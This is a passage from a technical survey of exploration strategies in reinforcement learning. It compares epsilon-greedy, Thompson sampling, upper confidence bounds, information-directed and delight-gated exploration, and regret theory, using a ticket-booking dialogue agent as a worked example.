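Even a correct variance for every action doesn't show how the actions' uncertainties are correlated. O'Donoghue and colleagues draw a random value for each action independently. Janz and colleagues tested this on a task in which one of two moves continues the episode, the other ends it, and the only reward comes after $L$ correct moves in a row. They proved that if the draws are independent and the two actions in each state have the same mean value, the agent completes the sequence with a probability of at most $2^{-L}$ per episode. For ten moves that is 1 in 1,024, no better than choosing moves at random, whatever the variances. The result applies to Thompson sampling. An upper confidence bound uses only the mean and variance of each action, so it can still benefit from carrying variances back from later steps.

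Bootstrap heads, epinets and Bayes-by-Backprop escape this particular proof, because one draw fixes the values of all actions in all states together. Janz and colleagues obtain the same property from the last-layer regression. Their method, Successor Uncertainties, estimates $\psi(s,a)$, the discounted sum of all the features the agent expects to meet after taking action $a$. A Bayesian regression of immediate rewards on features then gives a single weight vector $w$ with mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$, from which

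$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}\left[Q(s,a),\,Q(s',a')\right] = \psi(s,a)^\top\,\Sigma_w\,\psi(s',a')$$

An unknown reward three steps ahead now adds uncertainty to every action that leads towards it, and one draw of $w$ raises or lowers the estimated values of all those actions together. However, the method treats $\psi$, and therefore how the environment responds, as known, so Janz and colleagues warn that it may underestimate uncertainty. That could be a serious omission in a booking service, where the designer knows what a completed booking is worth and is mainly uncertain about how customers will respond.

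## Turning uncertainty into a choice of action

An estimate of uncertainty does not by itself tell the agent what to do. The agent also needs a rule that weighs what an action is likely to earn against what it could learn by trying it. The main rules differ widely in how much reward they give up along the way, as a small example shows. Suppose that at one point in a conversation the ticket-booking agent can make three moves:

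| Action | Estimated value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 |

The standard deviations measure epistemic uncertainty. The agent's estimates for A and C are precise, but it has rarely tried B. If the posterior is Gaussian, there is a 37% chance that B is better than A, and almost no chance that C is.

Epsilon-greedy doesn't use the last column. With an epsilon of 0.1, it takes B and C about 3.3% of the time each. Compared with taking A, the expected loss is 1 for each try of B and 8 for each try of C, which averages about 0.30 per step. C accounts for 0.27 of that loss, although trying it teaches the agent almost nothing useful.

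### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one Q-function from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one:

$$\tilde{Q} \sim p(Q \mid \mathcal{D}), \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s,a')$$

This means picking a random member of an ensemble, or a random index for an epinet. William Thompson proposed the method for clinical trials in 1933. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), researchers largely ignored it for most of the next eight decades.

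In the example, each draw gives one plausible value for each action, and the agent takes B when B's value comes out above A's. The difference between the two has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.04$, so

$$P(\text{B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-1}{3.04}\right) \approx 0.37$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The agent therefore tries B exactly as often as B is likely to be the better action. It almost never tries C. The expected loss is about 0.37 per step, which is more than epsilon-greedy's 0.30.

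Now suppose the agent has tried B many times, and B's standard deviation has fallen to 0.3 while its estimated value is still 9. Thompson sampling now chooses B only 4% of the time and loses about 0.04 per step, while epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon still loses 0.30. Directed exploration can therefore serve users worse than epsilon-greedy at first but better later.

How long the period of high losses lasts depends on how quickly the agent learns. Suppose single results of B have a standard deviation of 3 and B's estimate stays at 9. After $n$ trials of B, the agent's uncertainty about B's average is $3/\sqrt{n+1}$, which reaches 0.3 after 99 trials. The total loss from Thompson sampling falls below that of epsilon-greedy much sooner, after roughly 15 steps. If B's results varied ten times as much, the agent would need about a hundred times as many trials to learn the same amount, and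 epsilon-greedy would have the lower total loss for more than 1,000 steps.

The number of actions matters too. If 37 of the ticket-booking agent's 39 actions were like C, epsilon-greedy would lose about 0.76 per step, while Thompson sampling would still lose 0.37. This comparison assumes the agent has already learned that the 37 actions are bad, which isn't true of a new agent.

Russo and colleagues warn against a common mistake in applying the rule, which is to draw a plausible single outcome for each action instead of a plausible value for its average outcome. An agent that does this might never settle on the best action.

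Russo and colleagues also describe cases that suit Thompson sampling badly. If a gambler has fewer plays than a slot machine has levers, it is better to stay with the best lever found early on than to keep looking. The same applies to an agent that must learn each user's tastes afresh from what may be only a few interactions. Thompson sampling also stops exploring as the posterior narrows, which is a mistake if users' preferences change. Russo and colleagues suggest discarding or discounting old data so that the agent never becomes completely certain.

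### Holding one draw for a whole episode

So far we have considered each choice on its own, but in a conversation the agent may have to take several actions in a row before it learns anything. This requires deep exploration. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns, later known as DeepSea. A diver starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, with equal probability. The diver can reach the chest only by going right at every step, and each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$.

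A diver who moves at random reaches the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode, or about one in a million when $N$ is 20. Directed exploration also fails if the agent considers only immediate rewards and immediate information. Once such an agent knows which action moves it right from the starting square, it stops going right, because repeating that move carries a small penalty and gives no immediate information.

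Thompson sampling can find the chest if the agent keeps each draw from its posterior for a whole episode. The chest holds treasure in about half of the draws, and in those episodes the agent goes right whenever it knows how. Osband and colleagues calculate that its expected time to learn the best policy is at most $2N$ episodes, or 40 when $N$ is 20. An agent that makes a new draw at every step has the same posterior, but it may act as if the chest held treasure on one step and a bomb on the next. Even if it knows which way every action leads, it heads for the chest on only half of its steps, so its chance of reaching the chest in an episode is again $2^{-N}$.

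Bootstrapped DQN applies this idea by choosing one head at the start of each episode and following it to the end. In 2016, Osband and colleagues compared it with Thompson DQN, a version with the same network that chose a new head at every step. The task was to walk along a chain of states to a reward at the far end. They trained each agent for 2,000 episodes on chains of increasing length, with three runs per length. Only Bootstrapped DQN learned the long chains at a reasonable rate. Because both agents had the same architecture, the advantage came from keeping one head for the whole episode. DP-DQN, from *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), also acts on one sampled Q-function for an entire episode.

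Holding one draw for a whole conversation also concentrates the loss on fewer users. Suppose the agent chooses between A, B and C ten times in each conversation and updates its estimates only between conversations. If it redraws every time, about 99% of users meet B at least once, and the average user meets it 3.7 times. If it holds one draw, 37% of users meet B all ten times and lose 10 each, while the other 63% never meet it. The average loss is 3.7 per conversation in both cases. If users lose patience after several poor turns, holding the draw could drive more of them away even though the regret is the same. However, it also means each conversation follows a consistent plan, without the irrelevant turns that epsilon-greedy inserts.

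### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound replaces the random draw with optimism. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, used the ten heads of a bootstrapped network to compute a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each action, and chose

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\mu(s,a') + \lambda\,\sigma(s,a')\right]$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how optimistic the agent is. With $\lambda = 1$, the example's scores are 10.5 for A, 12 for B and 2.5 for C. At these scores, the agent always takes B and loses 1 per step, nearly three times as much as with Thompson sampling. But the agent can stop choosing B quickly. If single results of B have a standard deviation of 3 and its estimate stays at 9, B's score drops below A's after four trials and the agent returns to A.

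With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues used on Atari games, A scores 10.05 and B scores 9.3. The agent takes A, which has the higher estimated value, but learns nothing directly about B, which has a 37% chance of being better. It switches to B when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. Classical upper confidence bounds avoid getting stuck by slowly increasing the bonus for actions the agent has neglected. The rule for Q-ensembles doesn't do this, so the agent tries a neglected action again only if training on other experience happens to change that action's estimate.

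The right amount of optimism is hard to guess. Russo and colleagues simulated a service that recommends 100 items at a time out of 1,000 and learns from clicks. Over 20,000 rounds, total regret was about 72 for Thompson sampling, 135 for an agent that did not deliberately explore, and about 1,223 for a standard upper confidence bound. Cutting the bound's bonus to a twentieth reduced its regret to 115. The standard version did badly because it scored all 100 recommended items as if each were as attractive as the data allowed, which is very unlikely to be true of all of them together. With 50 items and ten recommendations at a time, a tuned bound had lower regret than Thompson sampling, 160 compared with 183. The tuned values came from repeated simulations, and an operator can't replay the same live users to find the best $\lambda$.

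A live service may also serve many people before it updates its network. If 1,000 users reach the same state between updates, an agent with a $\lambda$ of 1 gives all of them B. Thompson sampling gives B to about 370 of them if it makes a separate draw for each user, and it keeps collecting results for A in case A's estimate is wrong.

### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds both ignore actions that cannot be the best. This is usually sensible, but such an action can sometimes reveal which of the others is best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example in which one of $K$ actions has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. An additional action's reward is never more than 1/2, but its exact value identifies the action with reward 1. Both methods never choose this additional action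 and test the $K$ actions one at a time.

Their alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses a probability distribution $\pi$ over actions that minimises

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

Here $\Delta(\pi)$ is the regret the agent expects in this round, and $g(\pi)$ is the information it expects to gain about which action is best. The rule therefore minimizes squared regret per unit of information. In the example, the agent takes the revealing action once and the winning action from then on.

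A more practical case is a shop that shows several products at a time to a customer of unknown type. Thompson sampling guesses the type and fills the display with products for it, which would be the best display if the guess were right. Information-directed sampling shows products for several types, so with $m$ products on display it can identify the customer's type about $m$ times as fast. It also avoids collecting information that wouldn't improve the display. For example, if the shop could show its whole catalogue, the customer would always find their favourite, so information-directed sampling would not try to learn how the customer ranks the other products.

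Computing this information for a deep network is difficult. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, approximated it with the heads of a bootstrapped DQN. They built on *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (2018), which adapts the rule to problems where some actions have noisier results than others. Their regret estimate compares the most that any action could plausibly be worth with the least that action $a$ could plausibly be worth, and their information gain compares epistemic with aleatoric variance:

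$$\hat{\Delta}(s,a) = \max_{a'}\left[\mu(s,a') + \lambda\sigma(s,a')\right] - \left[\mu(s,a) - \lambda\sigma(s,a)\right]$$

$$I(s,a) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{\rho(s,a)^2}\right)$$

The agent takes the action with the lowest $\hat{\Delta}^2 / I$. A distributional network estimates the variance of each action's returns, and the noise term $\rho^2$ is that variance divided by the average variance over all actions. The spread of returns is the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it is useful here because the agent learns less from each trial of an action with erratic results.

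With a $\lambda$ of 1 and equal noise for every action, the three-action example gives these values:

| Action | Regret estimate | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.22 | 28 |
| B | 6 | 2.30 | 16 |
| C | 10.5 | 0.22 | 494 |

The agent takes B. If the variance of B's returns were ten times that of the others, B's ratio would rise to about 24 and A's would fall to about 9, so the agent would take A instead. In both cases, an agent using an upper confidence bound would choose B, and one using Thompson sampling would choose B 37% of the time.

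The deep version lacks two features of the original. Its information gain measures only what an action reveals about its own value, leaving out what it reveals about other actions. It also always takes the action with the lowest ratio, whereas the original can randomise between two actions. Russo and Van Roy show that an agent can get stuck if it chooses deterministically from its current beliefs alone. If it prefers an action whose value it already knows, it learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it repeats that choice forever. With the $\lambda$ of 0.1 that Nikolov and colleagues used on Atari, the agent in the three-action example takes A and could get stuck in this way.

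Nikolov and colleagues averaged scores over 55 Atari games, counting human performance as 100%. Their version without the noise estimate scored 757%, compared with 553% for bootstrapped DQN with the same architecture. They also changed the optimiser, so the new rule may not account for the whole difference. The scores come from each agent's best evaluation, with learning switched off, so they do not measure how much reward the agent gave up while exploring.

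Their uncertainty estimates carry information back from later steps, but they still compute the ratio one action at a time. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* proposes a version that counts the information the agent will gain over several future steps. This would let the agent take a poor step now to discover something later, but the calculation is much harder.

### Delight-gated exploration

In *Delightful Exploration*, Osband (2026) argues that "uncertainty alone is not a reason to explore". Osband was first author on the bootstrapped DQN paper, so this is a notable shift in emphasis. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds keep trying actions until they have resolved the uncertainty that matters. When there are too many actions for that, Osband notes, large systems usually fall back on epsilon-greedy, which limits how often exploration disrupts the normal policy. Osband accepts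 this limit but objects to choosing the exploratory actions at random.

Delight-gated exploration keeps epsilon-greedy's structure. With probability $1-\epsilon_t$ the agent follows its normal policy, called the host, which nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value. With probability $\epsilon_t$ it may override the host, but only with an action that passes a test. The test begins with the action's expected improvement over $v_t$, the highest current estimate:

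$$\mathrm{EI}_t(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f(a) - v_t,\, 0)\right]$$

Here $f(a)$ is the action's unknown true value. An action gets credit for the amount by which it might beat the current best, weighted by probability, and no penalty for the amount by which it might fall short. The agent then computes a surprisal $\ell_t(a)$, which is high when the host is unlikely to choose the action. It is the negative logarithm of the host's probability for the action, measured relative to the host's favourite and limited to a maximum of $L$. The product of the two is the action's prospective delight, and the action passes if

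$$\mathrm{EI}_t(a)\,\ell_t(a) \geq \lambda$$

In this rule, $\lambda$ is a threshold that actions must pass, not a degree of optimism. If several actions pass, the agent picks one with probability proportional to its delight. If none passes, it follows the host. Osband's earlier *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) used delight, there defined as the product of an action's advantage and its surprisal, to determine how strongly the agent learns from that action.

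The price is in units of reward. Osband's experiments use rewards on a scale of about 1, so the values in the three-action example should be divided by ten, which makes B's expected improvement about 0.076. If the host always takes A and the maximum surprisal is 10, B's delight is about 0.76, well above Osband's price of 0.1. C's delight is practically zero. With an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes B on 10% of steps and never takes C. On the original scale, it loses 0.10 per step, compared with 0.30 for epsilon-greedy and 0.37 for Thompson sampling. Once B's standard deviation has fallen to 0.3, B's delight no longer exceeds the price and the loss is zero.

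For actions the agent has never tried, the test gives a simple cut-off. Suppose each action succeeds with an unknown probability, and the agent initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected improvement of an untried action is then $(1-v_t)^2/2$, and no untried action passes once the current best estimate exceeds

$$v_{\text{off}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{L}}$$

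With a price of 0.1 and a maximum surprisal of 10, the cut-off is about 0.86. Six successes in a row with one action raise its estimate to 0.875, which is enough to rule out all untried actions, whether there are ten of them or a million. An upper confidence bound method that gives untried actions an infinite score would still try every one. If the favoured action then fails and its estimate drops below 0.86, untried actions become eligible again.

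Osband connects the test to a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, in which a searcher can open boxes, each at a cost, and keep the best prize found. The best strategy is to assign each box a threshold and stop when the best prize so far exceeds the thresholds of all unopened boxes. Delight-gated exploration uses the same condition, with $\lambda/\ell_t(a)$ as the cost of opening a box. An operator could therefore interpret the price as the value of sparing a user inconvenience, although Osband did not set it that way.

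#### Results

Osband tested the method on three kinds of problem with the same settings throughout. The first gave the agent 1,000 rounds to choose among between ten and 1,000 independent actions, each with a random probability of success. With ten actions, the method did about as well as Thompson sampling. As the number of actions grew, its regret stayed nearly flat, while the regret of Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy rose. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 rounds, an agent can't test everything, so settling on a good action is better than searching for the best. These results are averages over 100 runs.

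In the second set of tests, actions shared features, so trying one also gave information about others. The method had lower regret than both alternatives at every number of features and every noise level tested. The third problem was DeepSea, with grids of up to 50 rows and 1,000 episodes. Delight-gated exploration matched or beat posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling that draws a complete model of the environment for each episode. Epsilon-greedy rapidly fell behind as the grid grew.

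The DeepSea agent used a modified version of this rule because computing the exact expected improvement over a sequence of actions was impractical. Osband made a plan at the start of each episode and updated the agent's value estimates as the episode went on. An action counted as an improvement if its updated value was higher than its value in the plan. This replaces the possible gain from an uncertain action with the change in its average estimate. The result shows that a similar gate can work on a task that needs deep exploration, but it is weaker evidence for the original formula.

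#### Limits

The agents in these experiments used exact posteriors or small tables rather than deep networks. A deep Q-learning agent would have to estimate expected improvement from one of the approximate posteriors. If an ensemble were wrongly confident about an action, it would underestimate that action's expected improvement, and the gate would exclude the action. The agent must also score every available action, although Osband suggests scoring only a shortlist when there are too many.

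The price is designed to make the agent stop exploring early. In the three-action example, B stops passing when its standard deviation falls to about 1.1, when there is still a 20% chance that it is better than A. Stopping then could be a bad decision in a busy service, because knowing B's true value would be worth about 0.1 per conversation on the original scale, or 1,000 over 10,000 conversations, while another hundred trials of B would lose about 100. Osband recognises this problem and shows that the price should fall as the number of rounds grows. In a simplified model where one trial reveals an action's true value and the agent can explore on every round, the right price for 1,000 rounds is 0.005, which raises the cut-off from 0.86 to about 0.97, whereas the experiments used a price of 0.1.

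The limit on overrides is also looser than it sounds. Osband sets $\epsilon_t$ to $100/(100+t)$ after $t$ rounds, so it starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after 100 rounds and is still about 0.09 after 1,000. That allows roughly 240 overrides in the first 1,000 rounds, most of them early. A live service could use a small fixed epsilon instead, but would take longer to find a good action.

Osband proves that the agent overrides the host in favour of a clearly inferior action only a limited number of times. There is no bound on the regret of the complete method, because the host may keep choosing the wrong action. This appeared rare when the actions' success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but Osband warns that exploration could stop too soon under less favourable conditions.

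## What theory proves about random and directed exploration

No one has proved a bound on the total regret of delight-gated exploration, but researchers have proved bounds for several simpler rules. These proofs show that directed exploration does far better than random exploration in the worst case. Other work explains why epsilon-greedy still does well on many tasks, and why Thompson sampling can fail when its posterior is slightly wrong.

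### Constant and decaying epsilon

In a one-step problem with $K$ actions, let $\Delta_a$ be the amount by which action $a$ falls short of the best one on average. A fixed epsilon gives every action a chance of at least $\epsilon/K$ in every round, so after $T$ rounds

$$\text{Regret}(T) \geq \epsilon\, T \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} \Delta_a$$

The loss is proportional to $T$, no matter how much the agent has learned. If the estimates in the earlier three-action example are the true values, an agent with an epsilon of 0.1 keeps losing 0.30 per round, which adds up to 3,000 over 10,000 rounds and 30,000 over 100,000.

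The obvious remedy is to shrink epsilon over time, for instance as $\epsilon_t = c/t$. The cost of the random actions then grows only as $c \ln T$. But if epsilon shrinks too fast, the agent may settle on the wrong action. By round $t$ it has drawn each action at random about $(c/K)\ln t$ times. If single results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the best action leads the runner-up by $\Delta$, the chance that the agent still ranks the two wrongly is at most about

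$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{c}{K}\ln t\right) = t^{-c\Delta^2/(4K\sigma^2)}$$

The sum of these chances over all rounds is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which requires $c > 4K\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. To choose $c$ safely, the designer has to know $\Delta$, which is part of what the agent is trying to learn. With three actions and a standard deviation of 3, $c$ must be above 108 if the lead is 1 and above 10,800 if it is 0.1.

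No rule can escape logarithmic growth altogether. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound for every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem of a given class. For Gaussian rewards with a known standard deviation it is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\ln T} \geq \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_a}$$

The agent needs roughly $(2\sigma^2/\Delta_a^2)\ln T$ trials of action $a$ to be sure enough that it is not the best, and each trial costs $\Delta_a$. An action that is nearly as good as the best therefore costs more in total than a terrible one, because the agent takes so long to rule it out. Thompson sampling reaches this bound in the long run. For the three-action example, with a standard deviation of 3, the figures compare as follows:

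| | Loss after 10,000 rounds | Loss after 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon fixed at 0.1 (random actions only) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Epsilon of 108/t, at most 1 (random actions only) | about 1,790 | about 2,540 |
| Lai–Robbins bound (leading term) | about 187 | about 233 |

With a well-chosen decay, regret grows at the same rate as the bound, though here the constant is 16 times as large. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) derives a safer setting for a designer who doesn't know the gap. In one-step problems, an epsilon proportional to $T^{-1/3}$ keeps regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$ whatever the gap, but the designer must know the number of rounds, $T$, in advance.

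### One rewarded sequence

The difference becomes far larger when a reward requires several correct actions in a row. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps with $A$ actions at each, and only one of the $A^H$ possible sequences earns a reward. An agent that chooses actions uniformly at random finds that sequence with probability $A^{-H}$ per episode, so it needs $A^H$ episodes on average. With two actions and 20 steps, that is 1,048,576 episodes.

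Epsilon-greedy is no better at first. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a similar problem called the combination lock. Every Q-value starts at zero. Until the agent opens the lock, every reward it sees and every estimate of future reward is zero, so updates change nothing. All actions remain tied, and the agent chooses among them at random. A lock of only five moves would take the 39-action ticket-booking agent about 90 million dialogues to open.

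An optimistic agent assumes that any action it has not tried leads to the reward. Suppose that a wrong move takes it to a dead end it can recognise. In each episode it repeats the moves it knows to be right, and at the first step where it is unsure it tries something new. Every failed episode rules out one action at one step. There are at most $H(A-1)$ wrong actions to rule out, so the agent succeeds within

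$$H(A-1) + 1$$

episodes. That is 21 for the lock with 20 steps and two actions, and 191 for the ticket-booking agent's five-move lock.

Thompson sampling does nearly as well as optimism. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* compares exploration methods in DeepSea, a grid of $N$ rows where a diver can reach a chest that may hold treasure. It shows that an optimistic diver, who always assumes there is treasure, needs at most $N$ episodes to learn what is in the chest. Thompson sampling needs at most $2N$ on average. With 50 rows the limits are 50 and 100 episodes, while random play needs more than a quadrillion. A diver who simply maximises expected reward never learns what is in the chest, because its contents are worth zero on average and each step towards it carries a penalty.

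These agents know a lot at the start. The diver knows the map and knows that each action always has the same effect. The only things it doesn't know are which action is which and what is in the chest. When results are noisy, the agent must try each action many times, and the number of episodes it needs depends on the number of states.

### Two regret bounds for directed exploration

Jin and colleagues proved that ordinary tabular Q-learning becomes efficient if it explores by optimism. Their agent starts every Q-value at $H$, the highest return possible when each step pays between 0 and 1, and always takes the action with the highest value. After visiting a state and taking an action there for the $t$-th time, it updates

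$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_t\left[r + V(s') + b_t\right], \qquad b_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

Here $V(s')$ is the highest Q-value in the next state, capped at $H$, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. The bonus $b_t$ shrinks as the agent gains experience with the action. Because the bonus is part of the target, it also raises the values of earlier actions that lead to poorly known states. The learning rate $\alpha_t$ is just as important because it gives most of the weight to roughly the latest $1/H$ of the visits, so targets computed when the estimates of later states were still poor have little influence. Earlier guarantees for Q-learning with a plain average required a number of episodes exponential in $H$.

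With this bonus, Jin and colleagues bound the regret after $T$ steps, counted across all episodes, by

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{H^4 S A T}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A bonus that takes account of variance improves the leading term to $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, and no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. The square root of $T$ means that the average loss per step halves each time the number of steps quadruples. Nothing in the formula is exponential in the length of the episode.

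A polynomial bound can still be impractically large. An agent can lose at most $T$ in $T$ steps, so the bound is informative only once $T$ exceeds $H^4SA$, even ignoring constants and logarithms. For a 20-turn dialogue with 39 actions and only 1,000 distinct states, that is about 6.2 billion turns, or 310 million conversations. The bound shows how regret grows as problems get longer or larger, but it is useless for predicting how many customers a booking service would serve badly.

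The guarantee for randomized value functions belongs to the Thompson sampling family. Osband and colleagues analysed an algorithm called randomized least-squares value iteration, which adds random noise to the data, fits a Q-function to the result, and follows that Q-function for an episode. For a table of states, they bound its expected regret over $L$ episodes by

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{S A H L}\right)$$

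This Bayesian bound also grows with the square root of the total number of steps, $HL$. It holds on average over environments drawn from a prior that the designer chose, whereas Jin and colleagues' bound holds with high probability in every environment of the kind they consider. An agent could therefore satisfy the Bayesian bound and still do badly in an environment that is very unlikely under the prior.

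Later proofs narrowed that difference. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) gives a polynomial regret bound for every tabular environment, though not the tightest known. *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019) extends the guarantee to a modified version that generalises across states through function approximation. Its bound is larger than that of an optimistic method by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, where $d$ measures the size of the function approximator. The paper leaves open whether sampling always requires this extra factor.

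### When a nearby improvement is enough

The combination lock shows that epsilon-greedy can fail, but few designers deliberately build environments like it. Dann and colleagues asked what an environment must look like for epsilon-greedy to learn quickly. They started from the fact that epsilon-greedy explores by making small departures from the current best policy. It therefore doesn't have to find the optimal policy by chance, only a better policy close enough for those departures to reveal.

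They measure this with the myopic exploration gap. Let $f$ be the agent's current Q-function, $\pi_f$ the policy that always follows it, and $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ at a given step. For a table of states, the gap is

$$\alpha(f) = \sup_{\pi',\,c \geq 1} \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\left(V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi_f}\right) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mu^{\pi'} \leq c\,\mu^{\text{expl}} \ \text{ and } \ \mu^{\pi_f} \leq c\,\mu^{\text{expl}}$$

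for every state, action and step, where $\mu^{\text{expl}}$ belongs to the policy with the random actions included. The difference in brackets is how much better some alternative $\pi'$ is. The factor $c$ is large if the exploring agent seldom does what $\pi'$ would do. The number of episodes that the agent spends on poor Q-functions is at most of the order of $H^2d/\alpha^2$, apart from logarithms, with $d$ again a measure of the complexity of the problem. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the dependence on the gap is real.

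Dann and colleagues illustrate the gap with a grid on which the agent must walk 13 steps to a goal. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, the gap for some poor policies is $\frac{1}{2}(\epsilon/A)^{H/2}$. If there are also small rewards every $B$ steps along the shortest path, the gap is at least $\frac{1}{2H}(\epsilon/A)^{B/2}$, because the agent never has to change more than $B$ actions to do better. With four actions and an epsilon of 0.1, adding a small reward every two steps reduces $1/\alpha^2$ from about $3 \times 10^{21}$ to about one million.

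Small intermediate rewards can also mislead. If they lead away from the goal, epsilon-greedy follows them and gets stuck, and it is again exponentially unlikely to find the goal. A small reward for each relevant detail collected would help a booking agent, but a small reward for each turn the customer stayed might teach it to prolong conversations. Osband and colleagues suspected that the structure of Atari games explains much of epsilon-greedy's success on them. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, they observe that small rewards in many games always lie on the way to optimal play, and that random exploration would be hopeless if dying gave a small reward.

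From the gap, Dann and colleagues derived the first regret bound for epsilon-greedy in problems with several steps. Suppose the agent must change about $h$ actions to find an improvement, and the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1. Over $T$ episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim \epsilon H T + \sqrt{\frac{h A^h d H^3 T}{\epsilon^h}}$$

The left-hand term is the regret from random actions. At an epsilon of 0.01 in a 20-turn dialogue, it is at most a fifth of a booking per conversation. The right-hand term is the regret from following a policy that is still poor, and it shrinks as epsilon grows. The epsilon that best balances the two terms gives regret of the order of $T^{(h+1)/(h+2)}$. When $h$ is 1, a million episodes contribute a factor of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the square-root bounds. When $h$ is 20, the factor is about 530,000, which is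 close to losing a constant amount in every episode. To choose the best epsilon, the designer needs $T$, $h$ and $d$, but only $T$ is likely to be available. The analysis covers only a constant epsilon, while most deep Q-learning agents lower theirs during training.

### The effective horizon

Dann and colleagues worked with small illustrative problems. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, listed every state of 155 tasks from common benchmarks, including Atari games cut to at most 200 steps. They could then compute theoretical bounds exactly and compare them with deep agents' performance. They called Dann and colleagues' bounds impractical and often vacuous.

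In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would turn out best on average if it played at random from then on. PPO, a popular deep learning algorithm that also explores through randomness in its actions, solved 80 of these 104 tasks but only 15 of the other 51.

Some tasks need a little planning too. Suppose the agent tries every sequence of $k$ actions and then plays at random to the end of the episode, repeating this $m$ times for each sequence. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. In a deterministic task with $H$ steps, this takes

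$$H^2 A^k m = H^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m$$

steps of experience. The smallest $H_{\text{eff}}$ that works is the effective horizon, and it takes the place of the full horizon in the exponent. For the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, which has three actions, it is at most 10.2. The bound is then about 180 million steps, compared with about $10^{25}$ in the worst case. A DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even this bound was pessimistic by a factor of more than 100. On the combination lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the lock, and the theory correctly predicts failure.

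Across the tasks that a DQN solved, the rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the experience the DQN needed was 0.74, compared with 0.31 for a bound based on optimistic exploration. The effective horizon was worse at predicting how much a DQN would gain from extra intermediate rewards, with a correlation of 0.35. Calculating it also requires a complete table of the environment, so a designer cannot calculate it before launching a service.

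Customers respond unpredictably, so a fixed list of actions would not work for them. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same 155 tasks unpredictable by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random player's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. They also built an algorithm, SQIRL, that collects data by random play and fits a neural network to it by regression. It requires only that the network predict well on data like its training data, a much milder assumption than most theory makes. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and a DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed to solve.

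This is good evidence that random exploration often reveals enough, but it doesn't show that users would tolerate it. SQIRL learns the first action from episodes of entirely random play, then the second from episodes that are random after the first action, and so on. In a 20-turn dialogue, every customer in the first batch would talk to an agent that chose all its moves at random. The theorems bound how many such conversations the agent needs, but not the harm in each.

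### Varied users in place of exploration

In some one-step problems, the agent does not need deliberate exploration. The motivating examples in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) are doctors who may not ethically give a patient the treatment that looks worse, and advertisers who might permanently lose a customer. The paper studies an agent with two actions that predicts each action's reward as a weighted sum of the user's features $X$ and always takes the action with the higher prediction.

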